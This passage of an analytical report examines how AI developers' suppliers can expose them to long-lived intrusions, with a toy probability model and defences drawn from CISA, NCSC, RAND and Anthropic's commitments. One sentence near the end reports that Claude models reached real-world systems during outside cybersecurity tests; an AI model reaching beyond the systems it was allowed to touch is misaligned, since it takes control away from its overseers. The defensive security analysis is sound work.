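Other agencies did worse. Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023) reports that 159 of the 190 departed Immigration and Customs Enforcement staff whom auditors checked still had access after their last day, 25 of them for at least 45 days. *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) reports that 15 per cent of the contractor accounts that auditors identified at Customs and Border Protection stayed open too long after their users had left. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry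 association, describes a financial company where more than 60 per cent of outside users could still connect months after their contracts had ended, but it doesn't name the company, so this is only an anecdote.

AI developers may be better or worse than these agencies at closing old accounts. The IRS relied on officials to enter each departure into a personnel system by hand, and a young technology company is more likely to have automated this. But it may also be growing so fast that it hasn't made anyone responsible for closing them.

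These audits counted people's accounts, which an organization should close when their owners leave. The keys and tokens that programs use have no equivalent departure date, so they are easier to forget.

### Roles and permissions that widen

Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring platform that used AI interviews to match technology companies with engineers abroad. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it to find experts to produce training data, according to 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026) reports that about 91 per cent of Mercor's $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that develop AI models. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs simulated workplaces for training models.

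Each change in Mercor's business gave it more that a spy might want. It first held CVs and interviews, then added clients' grading criteria, and now also has the tasks used to train a developer's next model. A client that judged Mercor a low risk as a recruiter would have had to reassess it at least twice to keep that judgement up to date.

Handshake, a job site for American graduates, took a similar path. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg put its annual revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion before it pays its workers. In an undated customer story, Surge AI says its work for Anthropic includes rating answers, supplying experts in law and medicine, running jobs through Anthropic's own connected tools, and attacking the model's safeguards to find weaknesses.

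A wider role doesn't necessarily bring wider access to the developer's systems, since a vendor can do much of this work on its own computers. But permissions also accumulate when nobody removes old ones. At Customs and Border Protection, 17 per cent of employees who moved to new posts kept access they no longer needed. FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* adds that more than 76,000 users, including contractors, could use a powerful account that let them change other people's passwords. The agency blamed human error and said it had been unable to accurately track changes to accounts' access.

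### The cost of waiting

Known intrusions using the program BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, and they show how little work a long stay can take. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe intruders with suspected links to China who typically worked through one infected machine and kept two or more others in reserve. One copy of the program, installed after the victim began investigating, contained a timer that stopped it from contacting its operators until a date months ahead. While it waited, it needed no attention and gave anyone watching the network nothing to notice. The intruders presumably installed it at that point so that it would outlast the clean-up.

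The victims included software providers and outsourcing companies, and Yoder and colleagues think the intruders may have targeted them partly to reach their clients. Yoder's team never saw the intruders use the same malware or internet domain against two victims, so a list of indicators from one victim would not have helped the next.

An intruder who keeps access for later still risks exposing it with each use, and needs staff to check regularly that stolen passwords still work, as APT10 did. A state can probably afford this for a few dozen footholds, but there is no public figure for the cost.

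Early access is useful later only if it still works. Data stolen in 2019 about how to train GPT-2 is of little use now, but a login stolen that year could be far more useful if it still gave access to a developer's systems, because developers now keep secret much of what they used to publish. In April 2026, Anthropic would not offer Mythos to the general public, let alone release its weights.

### A calculation with invented numbers

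Suppose a developer has *k* suppliers. An intruder compromises each of them with probability *p*, and each year defenders remove any given compromise with probability *h*. The chance that one particular supplier starts out compromised and is still compromised after *t* years is *p*(1 − *h*)^*t*. If the suppliers are independent of each other, the chance that at least one compromise survives is:

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *h*)^*t*)^*k*

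If each of 30 suppliers starts with a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, and each compromise has a 40 per cent chance of being removed each year, the chance that a given supplier is still compromised after three years is 0.05 × 0.6³, or 1.08 per cent. The chance that none of the 30 is still compromised is 0.9892³⁰, or about 72 per cent, so there is about a 28 per cent chance that at least one is.

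| Yearly chance of removal | At the start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 79% | 60% | 28% | 11% |
| 60% | 79% | 45% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 79% | 26% | 1% | 0.05% |

These are the chances that an intruder still has a route through some supplier. The chance of stolen weights is much lower.

Halving either the developer's number of suppliers or the chance of compromise cuts the three-year figure from 28 to 15 per cent. Doubling the removal rate from 40 to 80 per cent cuts it from 28 to about 1 per cent, because the rate applies again every year.

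Mandiant's dwell times give a rough idea of realistic removal rates. If intruders run the same risk of removal every day, an average stay of 393 days means that defenders remove about 60 per cent of them within a year. For espionage, the median stay of 122 days means that they remove about 87 per cent, which would bring the three-year chance down to 0.3 per cent. Both rates are probably too high, because they leave out undiscovered intrusions and because defenders may find an intruder without removing it.

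The number of suppliers is also uncertain. An employee at the web-hosting company Vercel connected an AI tool to a work account and gave it broad permission to read company data. According to Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, Vercel had no contract with the tool's maker and did not have it on any list of suppliers. Attackers broke into the maker and used that permission to enter Vercel. If a developer lists 30 suppliers but really has 60, the three-year chance at 40 per cent removal is 48 per cent.

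### Shared software, shared suppliers and re-entry

The formula assumes that each supplier is compromised independently, but real suppliers often use the same software. Suppose an intruder can get into the 30 suppliers only through one program that they all run, and has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Each supplier still has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, but the intruder gets into either all of them or none.

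On these assumptions, the chance of a surviving route after three years falls from 28 to about 5 per cent. But if the intruder gets in and each supplier cleans up separately, the result is much worse, with six or seven footholds surviving on average. If a single software update removes the intruder from every supplier at once, the chance of a surviving route is about 1 per cent. In practice, popular software, such as the library through which intruders reached Mercor, attracts more attackers, so the 5 per cent may be too low.

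Shared suppliers matter more to an attacker targeting several developers. If five developers each have 30 suppliers of their own, the attacker has to try 150. If all five use the same 30, the attacker only has to try those 30 for the same 28 per cent chance of a route to whichever developer turns out to be important.

Estimates of how long an intruder's access will last are too low if they ignore re-entry. Intruders repeatedly returned to HPE's network after being removed. If one removal in four fails for this reason, an annual removal rate of 80 per cent is effectively 60 per cent, and the chance that access lasts three years rises from about 1 per cent to about 6 per cent.

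### Reasons to doubt the argument

A foothold can survive for years without giving an attacker access to anything valuable. A developer that grows from a few dozen employees to several thousand replaces most of its computers and often its whole login system, so an account from its early days may open an empty server, or nothing. A key with an expiry date stops working even if nobody remembers to revoke it. Even if the account still works, the developer has probably built its training systems separately, and a supplier's old login may never have had permission to use them.

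AI developers also change suppliers. OpenAI told Metz that it had begun winding down its use of Scale before Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale, because it needed more specialised expertise. OpenAI came to rely more on newer vendors, including Mercor, which did not exist when Scale began its work on GPT-2. Reuters reported that Google also planned to leave Scale. An intruder who had waited inside Scale for years would have stopped seeing work from two leading developers at about the same time.

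Individual contractors come and go much faster. Katya, a Mercor worker in the Chinese article, had been on her first project for two days when the company paused it, and it cancelled the project a few days later. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and managers referred only to "the client". A spy in her place would have had two days of access to an unidentified developer's work. But Mercor offered her another project within days, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. Rapid turnover makes it hard for a spy to keep one position but easy to get a new one, and it doesn't remove an intruder from the vendor's own servers.

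The attacker also has to guess which developers will matter. In 2019 Anthropic did not exist, and few people would have listed OpenAI among the world's most important espionage targets. An attacker can avoid some of this guessing by breaking into a supplier with many clients. Mercor, for example, works for the leading developers and for younger companies such as Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI. But the attacker then has to guess which suppliers will last, and even one that looks like a safe choice, as Scale would have in 2019, may not.

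Finally, the attacker could ignore young developers and break in once it is clear who has the best models. Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit a new software flaw about seven days before a fix is available, on average, so even a company that installs every update promptly is exposed for a time. Attackers can also get access from someone else. In 10 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, they got in through an earlier compromise. An attacker who waits wastes nothing on developers that fail and runs no risk of discovery in the years before there is anything to steal.

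### What decides between the two views

Early access is worth most to an attacker when breaking in later has become hard. In the third year of the invented example with 40 per cent removal, old compromises give the attacker a 28 per cent chance of having a route. If new attempts that year still succeed against 5 per cent of suppliers, those attempts alone give a 79 per cent chance. Adding the old footholds raises this only to about 85 per cent, so the early effort was hardly worthwhile.

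Now suppose that suppliers have improved their defences, and new attempts succeed against only 0.5 per cent of suppliers. The attacker's chance is then 14 per cent without old footholds and 38 per cent with them. The old and new routes are equally likely to work when the success rate of new attempts has fallen to 1.08 per cent, about a fifth of its original level. With 80 per cent removal, that rate would have to fall to 0.04 per cent, which is hard to imagine in three years. The timing argument therefore holds only if footholds are removed slowly and suppliers get much better at keeping out new intruders.

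So far there is little sign of such an improvement. Mercor and Fireworks already had important clients when they were breached in 2026, and nothing public suggests that the intruders had prepared years ahead. For now, an attacker can probably reach an AI developer through a supplier without having started early. Starting early would matter more if suppliers became much harder to enter but did not search for intruders already inside.

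Whether old access still matters also depends on whether it carries over into the developer's new systems. This is most likely for IT support firms and business software, because a growing company usually moves their accounts and tokens to the new systems to avoid interrupting work. A labeling contractor's login is the least likely to carry over, since it belongs to one project and may last only days. The labeling vendor's own servers fall in between. An attacker with a foothold there can keep it as long as the vendor keeps its clients, and can read each new set of instructions as it arrives, but may never be able to reach the weights.

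## How a client can limit what a supplier's compromise reaches

A client controls the accounts and connections it gives its supplier, even though it can't run the supplier's security. CISA published the first full list of measures for clients in its October 2018 alert. It warned that no single measure is enough, and wanted clients to make intrusions harder and push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. In May 2022 the security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published a joint advisory, *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers* (NCSC, 2022).

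| Subject | CISA, 2018 | NCSC and partners, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's accounts between jobs | Consider disabling them | Disable them |
| Administrator groups | Keep the provider's accounts out | Same |
| Second proof of identity at login | No advice | Require it on every provider account that reaches the client |
| One administrator credential for several clients | No advice | Forbid it in the contract |
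| Monitoring run by the provider | Ask the provider what to expect | Require the provider to show its own activity too |
| Keeping central logs | At least one year, two if possible | At least six months for the most important |

### Turning access off between jobs

If a client enables a provider's account only while there is work to do, a stolen password is useless most of the time. For example, an account needed for two two-hour jobs a week would be enabled for 4 of 168 hours, or about 2 per cent. APT10's "Tuesday team", which tested stolen passwords, would usually have failed to log in to such an account, and each failure would have left a record for the client to investigate. In the Australian case, the intruder could not have used the support account on 19 September 2016 unless the provider had a job open at the time.

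An intruder inside the provider can get around this by waiting for a job to start and using the account while the engineer does. Brief access may be enough. The Australian intruder installed malware 25 seconds after logging in, and disabling the account an hour later would not have removed it. The intruder might also file a false support request, so the client needs to confirm unexpected jobs with someone it knows at the provider.

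Clients can overlook closing a supplier's account, as NCSC and its partners note, so it helps to set each account to expire with the contract, as CISA recommends. CISA also advises removing accounts that nobody has used for 30 days, but this won't catch an abandoned account that an intruder uses regularly.

Programs are harder to restrict than people. A backup program may have to run every night without anyone present, as ConnectWise's did. The client can limit which data the program's credential can access and which addresses it works from, but can't keep the credential disabled for most of the week.

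### Limiting what an account can do

CISA advises clients never to put a provider's accounts in the groups that control a whole Windows domain, and to let each account reach only the systems the provider manages. If the Australian provider managed only workstations, this rule would have blocked the first login to the domain controller, and the intruder would have needed another credential before copying the company's accounts.

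CISA also recommends account tiering, in which the most powerful accounts never log in to ordinary machines. An intruder who stole passwords from a workstation would then find only credentials for other workstations, and would have to break into a better-protected machine to get more powerful ones.

Limits on a provider's access help least when a client has outsourced everything, because the provider then needs access to every system. If it runs the domain controllers, it also needs powerful rights on them. The client can keep control of the login system and outsource the rest, but it needs employees who can run that system.

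Even if a supplier has read-only access, a client has to remove passwords and keys from any data the supplier can read, as Cursor's losses through Fireworks showed.

CISA recommends checking the membership of administrator groups every week and suggests automating the check. A weekly check could expose an intruder who promotes an account and then stays for months, but it is too slow for Storm-0940, which sometimes gained privileged access within three hours. An automated check needs an accurate list of who should be in each group. Many ConnectWise clients apparently lacked such a list when they found that ConnectWise's programs had administrator roles.

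### Separating clients from one another

A client can require its provider to connect through a dedicated virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that no other client uses. CISA advises ending the link in a buffer zone outside the internal network and allowing only the kinds of traffic the provider needs. NCSC and its partners also want providers to keep clients' data separate and use different administrator credentials for each client.

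These measures would have interfered with APT10's "push" of stolen archives out of a client's network. If the link carried only remote-control sessions, the group's tools for bulk copying would not have worked over it, and the blocked attempts would have appeared in the client's logs. But a provider that also makes backups has to move large files, so the filter would let similar traffic from an attacker through.

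A client also can't tell from a dedicated link alone who is using it, because an intruder on the provider's jump server connects from the expected place with a valid certificate. CISA recommends replacing certificates at least once a year and considering replacement every six months. This limits how long a stolen certificate works, but an intruder who is still on the provider's machine can steal the new one.

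Clients can inspect only their own end of the connection, so they can't see whether a provider's engineer uses one laptop for ten clients or the same password for two. CISA's first alert, in April 2017, could suggest little more than asking providers whether they had checked their own systems for intruders. The 2022 advisory recommends making separate credentials for each client a contract term, but a client still needs an audit to find out whether the provider complies.

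### Making unusual activity visible

The Australian client received its first warning in March 2017, about a login on 19 September 2016. If it had kept logs for only six months, the minimum in the 2022 advisory, it would have deleted the record of that login on about 19 March, possibly just before the warning. Keeping logs for a year would have preserved the record. But a year is still shorter than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, and even two years might not have covered Hewlett Packard's first known infections. ACSC's recommendation of 18 months is a better minimum for a company that expects spies to target it.

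The client also has to keep the logs where the provider can't change them. CISA recommends a central log server isolated from the internet and the internal network. At Ericsson, the intruders altered logs, and a separate copy would have let investigators compare the two versions.

To recognise unusual activity, the client needs a baseline, a record of what its systems and accounts normally do. APT10's habit of connecting to several machines for about five seconds each would stand out if the provider's engineers normally spent twenty minutes on one. But if a company records its baseline after an intruder has arrived, it may include the intruder's activity as normal. Hewlett Packard would have had this problem if it had started recording in 2011, because intruders were already in its systems.

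Limiting the hours when a provider can log in works better in some countries than others. APT10's operators were mostly active from midnight to 10:00 UTC. A client in New York that allowed logins only from 09:00 to 17:00 local time would have shut them out for all ten hours. The same rule in Sydney would have shut them out for only three or four, because office hours there overlap with China's. Many clients also want their provider to do maintenance at night, which this rule would prevent.

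NCSC and its partners describe another test, which is suited to detecting a group that regularly checks stolen passwords. The client changes the passwords of its sensitive accounts and tells the legitimate users by phone or in person, not by email. If someone then tries an old password, either an employee has forgotten the change or somebody else has a copy.

These measures are much weaker if the provider runs the client's monitoring. An intruder with the provider's rights may be able to silence alerts or delete records, and the provider may not report what it finds. The 2022 advisory recommends that clients secure a contract that lets them see the provider's presence, activities and connections, and that they make sure someone audits the provider's accounts. A small client can at least send a copy of its login records to a second firm. Someone still has to read those records, and even a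 company with its own alerts may miss the misuse of a supplier's valid credentials, as Uber did.

### What RAND proposed for AI developers

RAND, an American research organisation, adapted this kind of advice to protecting AI model weights from theft. Drawing partly on interviews with 32 experts, RAND (2024) described five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The requirements for suppliers become much stricter from level 2 to level 4.

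| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Requirements for suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | The security team reviews every new supplier |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Suppliers that could reach sensitive material match the developer's own security; no outside service can reach the weights |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Third parties never get access to the weights or the protected machines that hold them |

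Defending against an operation like Cloud Hopper would presumably require RAND's level 4. Level 3 still lets a developer store weights with a cloud company on a network reserved for sensitive data, so RAND evidently did not count the company that owns the machines as an outside service with access. At level 4, RAND doubted that an ordinary cloud service could provide the necessary isolation.

Some of RAND's other proposals would work even if nobody recognised the intruder. One option at level 3 is to let researchers run their own code on the weights, but limit the machine's output to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. Attackers might need only part of the model or a compressed version, so RAND advises setting the limit well below what the model's full size suggests.

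The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide to how much security a developer needs, not as a standard for testing compliance.

Suppliers can expose more than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to training methods and technical know-how. Suppliers that could expose these include chat services, document tools, security software that can read the developer's code, and contractors. Under the paper's recommendations for level 2, developers should share sensitive research only with people who need it and promptly remove departing contractors' access. At level 3, administrators should receive rights for a specific task, and the system should remove those rights automatically after a set time.

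Such measures can't stop a data-labeling expert from carrying an insight to another client, so the most reliable protection is to tell the expert less.

The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) recommends "know your supplier" checks on the other organisations in an AI supply chain. It argues that ordinary security practices already cover many of the risks, and that developers should work out where AI needs extra measures.

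### What Anthropic has committed to

In its May 2025 account of new safeguards, Anthropic said that outside partners running its models must have security controls equivalent to its own, including limited roles for staff, separation from other systems, logs, and approval before anyone deploys a model. The commitment seems to cover hosting partners but doesn't clearly extend to labeling vendors.

An employee who wants access to the weights needs a second person's approval, a physical security key and a stated reason, and the permission expires automatically. The safeguards were not designed to stop state-backed attackers who specifically target Anthropic, such as a group repeating Cloud Hopper against it.

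In its recommendations for the whole industry, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives central control of third-party applications and software updates as an example of protection against opportunistic theft. The company expects to meet the recommendations for its lowest danger threshold but doesn't guarantee it. For some more dangerous models, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

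The policy also introduced a public list of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments". Anthropic grades its own progress on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) leaves out some details that attackers could use. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from fully comparing the goals with the results.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests after Claude models reached real-world systems during them. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reports that the tests have resumed with stricter requirements for third parties. Overly strict limits on testers may prevent useful safety checks. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that developers and testers agree on standard levels of access, from querying a model to examining its internal workings.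 A developer could then grant the lowest level a test requires.

There is less public evidence of how well these controls work in practice. Outside experts audited the initial design of Anthropic's 2025 safeguards and suggested improvements, and the company holds security certifications that required audits. These are better evidence than a promise, but outsiders can't learn from a general security certificate how many former suppliers still have a working key.

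In both the Mythos and Cathedral incidents of 2026, suppliers' people or products gave more access than Anthropic intended. Neither incident proves that Anthropic broke a written commitment, since its promises about hosting partners and weights are narrower.

### Contract terms

Some protections need the supplier's agreement. The NCSC and its partners recommend that the contract specify who is responsible for securing systems, detecting intrusions and responding to them. Clorox and Cognizant are disputing a similar question in court.

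A right to audit lets the client check things it can't see from its own network. Asking for specific records is better than sending a general questionnaire. For example, the client could ask for a list of every person and program able to log in to its systems, then compare that list with its own logs. An audit may still miss a skilled intruder, as Hewlett Packard's own staff did.

Notice deadlines should start when the provider suspects an intrusion in its own network, even if it doesn't yet know which clients are affected. The 2022 advisory recommends notice of both suspected and confirmed incidents. Notification laws may set a minimum, but a contract can require more. If Fireworks had been required to notify its clients within 24 hours of finding the first break-in, Notion would have heard 26 days earlier. Uber would have heard by 7 October, possibly too late to protect its data.

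Limits on subcontractors matter because some of APT10's break-ins began with a provider's contractors. The client can ask for the subcontractors' names, require the same security from them and reserve the right to refuse one. It can't do this with everyone the supplier depends on, because some, such as the volunteer or small team behind a free code library, usually have no contract with the supplier.

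The client can also send less data and require the supplier to delete it when the job ends. Cursor's exposed records came mostly from 2025, so deleting them sooner would have left the intruder with fewer credentials. An AI developer can withhold its name from the workers, or divide a project among vendors so that none receives all the grading criteria. Dividing the work makes it harder to keep answers consistent, and workers can't apply criteria they haven't seen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose, at level 4, marking each team's copy of sensitive data differently, which helps trace a leak but doesn't prevent one.

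The client needs a plan for disconnecting the supplier, and should rehearse it. The plan lists every account, key and connection the supplier uses, and names someone who can order the disconnection at any hour. NCSC and its partners recommend keeping printed copies in case the network is unavailable. A rehearsal may reveal that only the supplier's staff know how to disconnect it, or that payroll stops when the supplier's account is disabled.

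Disconnecting the supplier would not have been enough in the Australian case or the ConnectWise attack, because the intruders had gained other credentials. The plan therefore has to include resetting the client's passwords and searching for accounts or keys that nobody recognises.

### Cost, speed and bargaining power

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the measures at levels 1 and 2 add little work. Level 3 noticeably restricts how people work, while levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation operates and might require government help. Even simple limits on suppliers can slow repairs. If a server fails at three in the morning, someone has to wake up to enable the provider's account, unless the client has an emergency account that triggers an alert when used.

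Staffing is a larger obstacle for a small developer. RAND's level 3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. Two dozen people would be 60 per cent of a company of 40, and the 5 per cent requirement is the larger one only above 480 employees. A young developer therefore can't adopt all of level 3, but it can choose the parts that will be hardest to add later.

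| Measure | While the developer is small | After it has grown |
|---|---|---|
| A list of suppliers' accounts and keys, each with an owner and expiry date | Quick, because there are few | Staff must trace old keys and risk breaking programs that use them |
| A separate account for each supplier | A setting to choose at the start | Staff must replace shared accounts across many systems |
| Central logs | Little data to store | More expensive, and the missing years are gone |
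| Restricted ways of using model weights | Few research tools to adapt | Researchers must rebuild tools that assume full access |
| Secure buildings and thorough staff vetting | Hard to justify, but possible to plan | Slow to introduce in a hurry |

RAND's 2024 report supports the entry on weights. It notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings gives users full access to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may one day need level 4 to start planning the buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks it requires now, even if they won't finish for years.

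A developer can often get better contract terms as it grows. A start-up that spends a few thousand dollars a year with a large software company will probably have to accept that company's standard contract, including its terms on audits and notice. The start-up can still choose between suppliers, withhold sensitive data, and set its own accounts to expire without negotiating with the supplier. If it signs for one year instead of five, it can ask for better terms sooner, once it is a more valuable customer.

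Large developers don't always use their bargaining power. Anthropic was an important customer for its labeling vendors, yet it left the vetting of workers to them. Better vetting would have cost money and slowed recruitment, and the vendors would probably have passed on some of that cost.
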